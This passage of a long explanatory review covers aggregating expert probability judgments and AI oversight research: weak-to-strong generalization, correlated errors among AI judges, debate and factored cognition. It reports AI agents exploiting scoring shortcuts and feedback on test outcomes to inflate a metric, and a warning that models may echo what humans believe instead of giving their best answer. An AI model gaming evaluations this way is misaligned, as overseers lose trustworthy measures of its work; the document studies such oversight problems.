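| Probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | .33 |
| The analysts' own | .23 |
| Random numbers, coherentized | .21 |
| The analysts' own, coherentized | .15 |
| 25% for every tribe | .13 |
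| Average of all 50 analysts, after coherentizing | .09 |

Coherentizing reduced the error by 35%, and averaging brought the total reduction to 61%. Both steps helped far more than ACH, but much of the improvement did not depend on what the analysts knew. Someone who read none of the evidence and gave each of the four tribes a 25% chance would have been more accurate than the typical analyst, even after coherentizing. That answer has an error of .13, about 40% below the analysts' original error. Only the further drop to .09 reflects knowledge of which tribes were more likely. Averaging more analysts' judgments also improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not.

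Averaging could not have achieved this without the correction. The average of the raw answers would still have added up to about 166%, so its four probabilities would have been off by at least .16 on average. Most of the analysts shared this error, but coherentizing can remove it without any known outcomes because the probabilities must add up to 100%. It doesn't remove the shared error of overlooking base rates, because analysts who overlook them can still give probabilities that add up to 100%.

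Most of the gain from averaging came with the first few people. Adding a second analyst and then a third each brought a clear improvement, but no single addition after that did.

A second experiment, reported in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), gave similar results. It compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them handle correlated evidence, but coherentizing and averaging their judgments produced large gains in accuracy. Karvetski and Mandel recount that participants' averaged judgments were more accurate before they used ACH than afterwards. The difference grew as the researchers averaged more people's judgments, which suggests that ACH added errors that participants shared.

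### What defenders of ACH say

The experiment tested ACH as an agency taught it to its own staff, but arguably not as Heuer designed it, because the analysts had only half a day of training and most did not apply the central scoring rule. Dhami and colleagues note that even official guidance departs from Heuer's design. A British defence handbook has analysts score how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true and then add up all the scores, which is closer to Bayes' rule than to Heuer's method.

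Defenders can also object that real evidence does not come with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason for ACH to help with messy problems if it fails on a tidy one. Karvetski and Mandel tested whether it helps with less exact evidence by asking 227 Canadian graduates whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence was described in words such as "likely" and in the codes intelligence agencies use to grade informants. These cases had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another and with that person's own reading of the evidence.

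ACH brought no improvement on any of these measures. When two cases had the same structure with the hypotheses reversed, ACH users' answers differed by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 for the control group. The gap between the groups was on the edge of statistical significance. An informant's claim that is as likely to be false as true should not affect the conclusion, but ACH users gave such claims about a third as much weight as perfectly reliable ones. However, the participants were not analysts, and consistent judgments can still be wrong.

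None of these tasks tested whether ACH makes analysts consider explanations they would otherwise miss, which may be its most useful function. The tribe problem included all four hypotheses, and everyone in the control group listed them. In the fault-tree experiments, people barely noticed missing branches, so a method that prompted analysts to look for them could be valuable even with a poor scoring rule.

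Structured methods have aims besides accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that a structured assessment leaves a record that colleagues can review and revise as events develop, and that it helps commanders understand what analysts mean. This is reasonable, but a record is useful only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion, and for nine of the 25 analysts using ACH, the final conclusion did not match their own matrix. Heuer also thought that a matrix could help teams discuss disagreements. Dhami and colleagues found little evidence on this, and in one study of nine student teams who used a shared version, the bias that ACH is meant to prevent was still present.

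*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) disputes many intelligence professionals' view that an imperfect technique is better than nothing, calling it "probably wrong". Analysts can also use other methods. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015), Mandel briefly taught 43 analysts to lay out the numbers in a problem as a branching diagram. The share who, in all eight problems, chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% after it. Their probabilities also became more coherent. Mandel tested them immediately after the lesson, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

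### Giving more weight to coherent people

If people who break the rules of probability also tend to know less, an analyst can use *coherence weighting*, which gives less weight to people whose judgments are less coherent. Unlike Cooke's performance weights, it doesn't require questions with known answers, only a few that are logically related.

In a study by Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy (2013), 58 psychology students gave probabilities for related statements on 60 topics. One set of statements was that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third. If a student answers 80%, 30% and 90%, the closest coherent answers are about 73%, 23% and 97%. The distance between the two sets of answers, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is about 0.115.

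Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, compare several ways of turning this distance into a weight. One of them is:

weight = e^(−β × distance)

A perfectly coherent person gets a weight of 1, and the analyst chooses β to set how much incoherence lowers everyone else's weight. The student in the example would get a weight of 0.89 with β = 1, 0.32 with β = 10, and almost 0 with β = 100. A very high β can leave only a few people in the average, which loses much of the noise reduction from averaging.

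In the 2013 study, coherentizing made the answers more accurate, and weighting the corrected answers by coherence improved accuracy further, by an amount Mandel and colleagues call substantial. With the 50 intelligence analysts, however, coherence weights did slightly worse than equal weights. Mandel and colleagues suggest that coherence indicated knowledge in the general-knowledge quiz, because students who knew who first walked on the moon could answer all the related questions consistently. The analysts all had the same facts about the tribes, so coherentizing may already have captured most of the benefit.

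Collins and colleagues reanalysed the quiz data and a much larger study of 2,858 people who had to combine statistical evidence. Coherence weighting helped in both kinds of task, but it sometimes reduced accuracy, especially in its harshest forms. It was less useful when the format of the questions made coherence trivial to achieve. If related questions appear side by side, for instance, even someone who knows nothing can make the numbers add up. Coherence on one task was also a weak predictor of accuracy on another.

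The method cannot detect a confident mistake. Someone sure that Aldrin was first would answer 0%, 100% and 100%. Those answers are perfectly coherent, so they would get full weight. If many people shared that belief, coherence weighting could increase its influence on the average.

### A prediction market for analysts

The US intelligence community has also run a classified prediction market in which its members forecast events. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared it with conventional analysis by posting 99 forecasts from 41 reports as questions on the market. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so experienced analysts who were not trading in the market estimated the probabilities those words implied. By this measure, the market was substantially more accurate than the reports.

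*Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019), a commentary on the study, urges caution, although Mandel favours aggregation and had recommended that agencies look into it. The five analysts who translated the reports into numbers had first stated their own forecasts of the same events, which could have influenced how they read the reports. Translation can also add error on its own. If a report's writer meant 85% by "likely", the analysts read it as 70%, and the event happens, the report scores worse than the writer's actual forecast would have. A fair comparison also requires that the traders had neither the reports nor news from after the reports were written when they made their forecasts.

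The result fits the IARPA tournament, where combined forecasts did well, but it cannot show that pooling opinions was the reason. The market also required numerical forecasts and showed traders the current consensus, either of which might have helped. If analysts recorded their own probabilities when writing reports, as they did in the Canadian unit, nobody would have to translate the reports into numbers.

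### The CREATE programme

IARPA's CREATE programme (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) tried to improve the reasoning in intelligence reports by combining structured methods with groups of people. It funded four academic teams to build competing software systems, and IARPA planned an independent test of all four. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg et al., 2020) reports that so many of the barely paid volunteers dropped out that IARPA ended the experiment early, without any statistically useful data. Dropout was high for all four systems, which suggests that getting people to follow long procedures is a practical problem.

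Korb and colleagues, who had built one of the systems, BARD, expected this and ran their own trial with paid participants. BARD users draw a network of causes and effects and enter the probability of each link. Team members work anonymously, see one another's contributions and revise their own, while a facilitator guides them towards an agreed answer. The software then applies Bayes' rule to the network. Unlike ACH, BARD requires users to enter base rates and can represent two reports as coming from the same source.

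The trial randomly assigned 256 people to work either in 25 teams using BARD or alone with ordinary office software. On each of three problems, the teams scored 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher than the individuals. If the individuals' scores followed a bell curve, even the smaller difference would put the average team ahead of about 92% of individuals.

Several features of the trial favoured BARD. Its developers wrote the problems, which were prone to the kinds of reasoning error that Bayesian networks are good at preventing. The problems also supplied the exact probabilities, so once a team had drawn the right network, the software could calculate the correct answer. Real analysts have to estimate those probabilities themselves, and any errors in their estimates will carry through to the software's answer. The trial also compared teams of six to nine with single people, so some of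 the advantage may come from having more people work on each problem. Comparing each team's answer with the average answer of the same number of individuals would show how much the network and the discussion add to simple averaging.

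## AI models that outperform the people or models that labelled their data

A neural network trained on people's judgments is also a model of the judge. Developers give it many cases, each with a *label* (the answer a person gave), and adjust its weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Like Goldberg's models of the clinicians, the network is trained without data on actual outcomes. Chatbot developers use such networks as *reward models*. People compare pairs of answers, a network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers the network scores highly.

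A large network differs from a linear formula mainly in its number of weights. A weighted sum of 11 test scores has too few weights to reproduce most of a clinician's noise, and it also omits habits that a sum cannot express. A large network has millions or billions of weights and can learn those habits, whether they are insights or prejudices. For one of Hoffman's judges, about half of what the formula left unexplained was systematic, and a network could learn that half given enough cases. The rest was noise, which a network could not predict on new cases because noise does not depend on the case. But it could memorise the noise in its training cases, which would distort its answers to similar ones.

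Given plenty of numerical labels, a network that minimises squared error learns the average label for each kind of case. Trained on labels from the four judges in the earlier example, it would predict their average, 58, which removes their noise but keeps their bias of 8.

### Copying a mixture of experts

Language models produce words or moves instead of numbers, and a rook move can't be averaged with a queen move. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) asks when such a model can outperform everyone whose data it learned from. It defines *transcendence* as achieving a higher average reward on the test cases than the best single expert. The average of Goldberg's 29 clinicians did not meet this demanding standard.

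Their basic setting assumes that all the experts face the same kinds of case and that a randomly chosen expert labels each one. For a case x, expert i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). With unlimited data, the model that predicts the labels best is the plain mixture of the k experts:

f(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)) / k

A model that draws its answers at random with these probabilities in effect copies a randomly chosen expert each time. Its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best expert's, so plain imitation never achieves transcendence in this setting.

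A model that imitates several people can do better or worse than they do if it always picks the most probable answer. Suppose three chess players face a position with one good move. Each finds it 60% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite bad move, which is different for each player. A model that imitates all three gives the good move a probability of 60% and each bad move about 13%. If it samples from these probabilities, it finds the good move 60% of the time, but if it always picks the most probable move, it finds the good move every time. Picking the most probable move is equivalent to taking a majority vote among the players. If all three instead played the same bad move 60% of the time and the good one 40% of the time, the vote would reduce the success rate from 40% to zero.

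Developers control this choice with a setting called *temperature*. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. With two possible answers, this is the extremizing formula with a factor of 1/τ. A temperature of 1 leaves the mixture unchanged, and a temperature near zero leaves only the most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can achieve transcendence at low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would beat the best expert.

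A model that picks the most common answer in its training data would outperform the experts who supplied it in two situations. In the first, a single expert knows the right answers but sometimes answers at random, and the model removes that noise, much as judgmental bootstrapping does. In the second, each expert knows one area and guesses at random elsewhere. If one of ten chess players knows the best of 20 legal moves and the other nine guess, the best move gets 14.5% of the choices and every other move gets 4.5%. Picking the most common move works here because the guesses are scattered, but it would fail if the nine shared a misconception.

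### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on the written moves of human games from the chess website Lichess. The models weren't given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each learned only from players below a certain rating. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish so that the researchers could estimate its rating.

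At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning rose by an average of only about two percentage points. The gain was much larger in a few positions, probably because avoiding an occasional blunder matters more than improving every move slightly.

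The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its data lacked diversity. Weak players make many different mistakes, which cancel out in a vote, while better players share more of the mistakes they still make. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less in the datasets that included stronger players, but those positions came mostly from openings and endgames, and there were only three datasets. A rating of about 1,500 may also be the limit for a small model that is not given the board position, since both successful models also reached about that rating.

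### Specialists and combined knowledge

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of voting *skill denoising* and add two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. They invented a large set of connected facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each believed some of these facts and some falsehoods, and trained language models on text generated by these experts.

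Denoising assumes that the experts write about the same topics, that the test questions come from those topics, and that the experts' errors are independent. In the simulation, a model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. False beliefs outnumbered true ones four to one but were scattered over many wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

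In *skill selection*, people write mostly about what they know, rather than all writing about the same topics. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and a doctor is the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates what it reads will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time in both fields. If each writes half the text in both fields, the model will be right only 60% of the time. Skill selection can work even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as they seldom write about it. In the simulation, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts. A company that assigns questions to labellers at random loses this advantage, because the labellers can't choose the topics they know.

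*Skill generalization* covers questions that no expert can answer alone. One expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, but neither knows where the book's author was born. It assumes that the facts share a structure and that the model learns this structure instead of memorising each answer. This was much harder than skill selection. A model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers were common. When the model could write out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%. Writing out the step splits the question into two that individual experts can answer, so skill selection is enough.

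### Weak supervisors and strong students

A model can also bring its own knowledge to the labels. Large language models learn a great deal from ordinary text before anyone trains them on a particular task, so even poor labels may be enough to indicate what the task is. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They used small models in place of human supervisors and large ones in place of AI systems that surpass people:

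1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels.
2. They had the supervisor label new examples, and trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to show what the student could have achieved.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − supervisor)

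A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one experiment, an old image-recognition network called AlexNet labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A newer vision model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so its PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%. A student with a higher PGR can still be less accurate. A smaller vision model had a PGR of 58% but an accuracy of only 60.7%, because it could not have done much better with correct labels.

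The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and the results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs closer in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
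| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers added 10 to 20 points |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, which there is little reason to expect from ordinary imitation. But the results were weakest in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods. The "correct" labels for reward modelling were themselves human preferences, so even a student with a PGR of 1 would keep any bias that the human labellers shared.

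A supervisor might also be reliable only on easy cases. Correct labels for easy cases help models with hard ones in some tasks but not others. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, the models improved on puzzles in general but not on the hardest ones. On the language benchmarks, large models trained on easy examples often did well.

### When the student copies its supervisor's mistakes

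With unlimited data, a student trained only to fit its supervisor's labels would copy the supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this process. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

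High agreement between student and supervisor is another sign of copying. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that made no mistakes would agree with it 70% of the time. Any higher agreement means that the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. In the experiments, agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, perhaps because a small model's mistakes don't fit what a large one has learned.

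Burns and colleagues then controlled the kind of errors in the labels. They converted science questions into long lists of numerical features. When the supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it barely improved on them. When the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student did far better than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, and the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. It had removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's systematic ones, as a linear model of a clinician would.

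Rewarding confident answers makes the student copy the labels less by strengthening its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. This helps if the student's earlier knowledge is right, but presumably it would also reinforce the student's misconceptions. Burns and colleagues found that this method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small.

A student model's internal activations may also contain information that its answers don't show. On a set of language tasks, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations with correct labels was right 72% of the time. After the researchers had trained the model on a supervisor's poor labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. Training on the poor labels had made the right distinction easier to extract from the activations, although extracting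 it still required correct labels.

Human supervisors may be harder to surpass than small models, because human errors are probably easier for a model to copy. Language models learn from human writing, so they may already represent what people tend to believe, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that a superhuman model could learn to predict what a human would say instead of giving its best answer. They add that their student models had probably seen human-level answers to similar questions in ordinary text, which could also make the results too optimistic. The vision models are some evidence against this second concern, since they had never seen image labels before AlexNet's.

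### What disagreement reveals

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount it fails to fit the labels. They call that amount the *misfit*:

student's squared error ≤ supervisor's squared error − misfit

The reason is simplest when the student can produce any weighted sum of a fixed set of features, and the truth is one of those sums. Training finds the sum closest to the supervisor's labels. The part of the labels left over must be error, because the student can represent all of the truth. This part is uncorrelated with the features, so removing it reduces the squared error by exactly the misfit, which is the squared size of the part removed. If the supervisor's squared error is 84 and the misfit is 20, the student's squared error is 64.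 The same thing happens in judgmental bootstrapping when a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome perfectly.

The theorem applies to predicting numbers, not to choosing between categories, and it covers only certain kinds of student, such as a network in which only the final layer is trained. The guarantee is weaker when data is limited or the student can only approximate the truth. Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The student's error was 3% to 19% higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, but the supervisor with the lowest value of error minus misfit still produced the best student.

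An overseer can measure the misfit between student and supervisor without knowing the truth, but misfit indicates a gain in accuracy only if the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, so that the student had the poorer features, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which the supervisor's labels, the trained student and the misfit are identical under two possible truths, so an overseer cannot tell which one holds. Under one, the student's squared error is 8.25 and the supervisor's is 11.25. Under the other, the student's is 4.25 and the supervisor's is 3.25, so the student is less accurate than its supervisor.

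Li and Cai show more generally that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine its value as a teacher. In another of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but a student trained on one group has an error of 3 and a student trained on the other has an error of 6. The student's error depends on how much of the supervisors' error it can represent and therefore learn. Comparing several supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not the error they share, so the overseer also needs some correct labels or a good deal of knowledge about how the supervisors learned. The theory covers only students that learn in a linear way, so it does not establish how many labels a fully retrained language model would need.

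Theorists have also asked how the student avoids some of the teacher's errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can correct a teacher that has overfitted its data if the student is trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. They also describe a student that learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and draws the hard ones from its earlier training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that existing explanations all assume the student has some advantage, such as greater capacity, a stronger penalty or an earlier end to training, and questions whether it needs one.

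### Models that fail on the same questions

If a student gains by disagreeing with its supervisor's errors, it should gain less when the two already make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure also accounts for the probabilities the models give and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

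A replication of the weak-to-strong experiment used 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the language tasks. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, students trained on the supervisors' labels 82.5%, and students trained on correct labels 86.3%. These averages imply a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 46%, meaning that training on the supervisors' labels closed about 46% of the gap between the supervisors and the students trained on correct labels. This is close to what Burns and colleagues found for their largest students.

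Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed more from their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −.85, but it shrank to −.35 once Goel and colleagues allowed for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Similarity still seems to matter, but much less than it did before the adjustment. On questions that the supervisor had answered correctly and the model trained on correct labels had not, the students were right 42% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that supervision gives students new knowledge as well as bringing out knowledge they already have. Part of that 42% could be chance, since two training runs of the same model will differ on some questions.

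Similarity between models also affects how they grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without seeing the solutions. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher than the smaller Qwen model on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

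Better models may make this problem worse. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A panel of strong models therefore removes less error than its size suggests. Models from the same family can also share weaknesses. *CritICL* (2026) compared Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that seven of their ten most common types of failure were the same. Two models can fail in the same ways on different questions, but the result suggests that it is risky to choose a supervisor from the student's own family.

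### Tests with newer models

By 2026, researchers had established that students can outperform weak supervisors on benchmarks, but not that the method helps to train leading commercial models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a test of both claims at Anthropic. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot answer is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and achieved a PGR of 0.23 at best.

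They then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their results, and reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days at a cost of about $18,000.

Several of the agents' methods resemble techniques for combining human judgments. One, with a PGR of 0.93, rewards the student for predictions that are confident and coherent, meaning that the student's probabilities that answer A is better than B and that B is better than A add up to 100%, whichever answer the student reads first. It also averages the student's predictions over both orders. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the label with the student's initial prediction. With a related aim, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise questions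 that the strong model can already answer, so that training can rely less on weak labels for those questions. A classifier trained on one set of science questions worked to some degree on other subjects.

The figure of 0.97 needs some caution, because the agents' search was partly fitted to outcomes that real overseers of superhuman work would not have. The agents never saw the correct labels for the test questions, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn the resulting PGR, which depended on those labels. They also exploited shortcuts. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the supervisor.

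Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new tasks. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on computer code, where the student's initial opinions were much less accurate. They also applied the method based on Bayes' rule to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the range of chance. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they asked it only for a one-word choice and didn't let it reason first.

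## Checking an AI's argument one step at a time

Weak-to-strong training relies on a supervisor's judgment of a whole answer. An overseer who can't judge the whole answer reliably can instead ask for the argument behind it and check each step, much as people estimate an unfamiliar quantity by estimating its parts. This helps only if a person or a trusted weaker model can judge the steps more reliably than the whole answer.

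### Who splits the question and who judges the parts

*Factored cognition* means breaking a hard piece of reasoning into small tasks for workers who each see little beyond their own part. The workers can be people or AI models, and another worker or a fixed rule combines their answers. Nobody knows how many hard problems can be solved this way. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, points out that humanity reached the moon even though no individual could have. The notes also describe a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs coordinated by grandmasters, which suggests that some skills don't divide well.

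*Iterated amplification*, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, turns factored cognition into a training method. A person splits a question, gives the parts to copies of an AI assistant and combines their answers, which lets the person answer harder questions than they could alone. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answers directly, and repeat the process with it. Each round has to preserve the assistant's good behaviour, because the next round builds on it. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Models that learned only from the parts did about as well as models trained on correct answers.

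In an early large-scale use of splitting, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model in 2021 to summarise books. According to the course notes, the model summarised short passages, then summarised the combined summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. People could check a summary against the ones it was based on without reading the book. According to the notes, most of the results were good, but the method may miss the overall plot. A detail that seems minor in chapter 2 may explain the ending, and if the first summary omits it, the later summaries can't recover it.

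In *debate*, two competing AI systems split up the argument. The original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), has two agents take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive version, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a human to settle.

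Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with an AI that submits a large change to a computer program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces through the function, and the opponent disputes a single step, a call to an external library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, and a person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

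| Proposal | Who splits the question | Who judges the parts | How the answers combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored cognition | A person or a model | Workers who see only their own part | Another worker or a fixed rule |
| Iterated amplification | A person | Copies of the current AI assistant | The person combines them, and a new assistant learns the result |
| Recursive debate | The AI debaters | A human, who settles the last disputed point | Whoever wins that point wins the debate |

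### How errors compound

When a formula or rubric adds or averages many scores, a mistake in one score has little effect on the result. If one of 20 scores is 10 points too high, for example, their average is off by only half a point. But a single false step can make an argument's conclusion worthless, so the natural rule is to accept the argument only if every step passes.

If a judge assesses each step correctly with probability p, and errors on different steps are independent, a valid argument with n steps passes with probability pⁿ. A judge who is right 95% of the time would accept a valid 20-step argument with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and so would reject almost two-thirds of such arguments. To accept 95% of these valid arguments, the judge would need about 99.7% accuracy on each step.

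The figure of 36% is too pessimistic if a judge's errors cluster. Someone who misunderstands a topic may make five mistakes in one argument and none in the next four, which leaves more arguments free of mistakes than if the mistakes were spread evenly. AI models' steps show both compounding and clustering. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators checked 1,860 steps in 200 AI solutions to hard mathematics problems. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. If its errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one fully correct solution among 72 of average length.

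The same rule is good at rejecting flawed arguments. If one of the 20 steps is false and the judge has a 95% chance of noticing, the argument passes only about 2% of the time. But the judge may reject it for the wrong reason. If the judge shares the misconception behind the false step, they will always accept that step, yet they will still reject the argument 62% of the time because they mistakenly object to at least one of the 19 sound steps.

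A test that counts only correct verdicts would credit a judge who rejects a flawed solution without finding the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects solutions from medicine, science, programming and other fields, with errors that experts have marked or described. Researchers can use these solutions to check whether a judge who rejects one has found what is wrong with it.

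### Voting on every step

If five judges vote on each step, and each judge is right 95% of the time with independent errors, the majority is right 99.88% of the time. A valid 20-step argument then passes about 98% of the time.

Shared errors remove most of this gain. In a simple model, the five judges all give the same answer on some fraction of the steps and answer independently on the rest. That fraction equals the correlation between their errors.

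| Judges per step | Correlation between their errors | Valid 20-step arguments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 36% |
| 5 | 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 38% |

Repeated votes from one AI model can be near the bottom of this table. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels made of copies of one Qwen model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for panels made of copies of a MiniMax model. Panels that mixed models from different developers also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

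Voting can also make a flawed argument more likely to pass. Suppose all five judges share a misconception that leads them to accept a false step, while their errors on the other 19 steps are independent. A single judge would accept the argument only 38% of the time, because they would often object by mistake to a sound step. The panel would accept it 98% of the time, because it makes almost no mistaken objections.

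When wrong answers differ from one attempt to the next, voting on each step can keep errors from compounding over a very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), language models solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system asked for at least three answers for each move and kept asking until one led by enough votes. A few moves needed noticeably more votes than the rest, which may mean that the models tended to make the same mistake on them. Shared misconceptions are unlikely in this puzzle because each move follows a simple rule, but the steps of a scientific or legal argument are seldom so clear-cut.

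### Ought's arguments about film reviews

In 2020 Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested factored cognition with people. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a tree of subclaims and short quotations to support the claim, even when the claim was false. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each participant saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The tree passed only if every step passed.

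The main analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgments. At least four people judged each step. Ought compared three versions of each tree:

| Depth | What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | .55 |
| 1 | The claim with quotations for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | .65 |
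| 2 | Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | .69 |

The counts for the two shallower versions include two extra trees. Rejecting every claim would have scored .51, so splitting the argument seems to have helped, but most true claims were still rejected. The improvement from depth 1 to depth 2 is about one more correct verdict, and Ought does not treat it as established.

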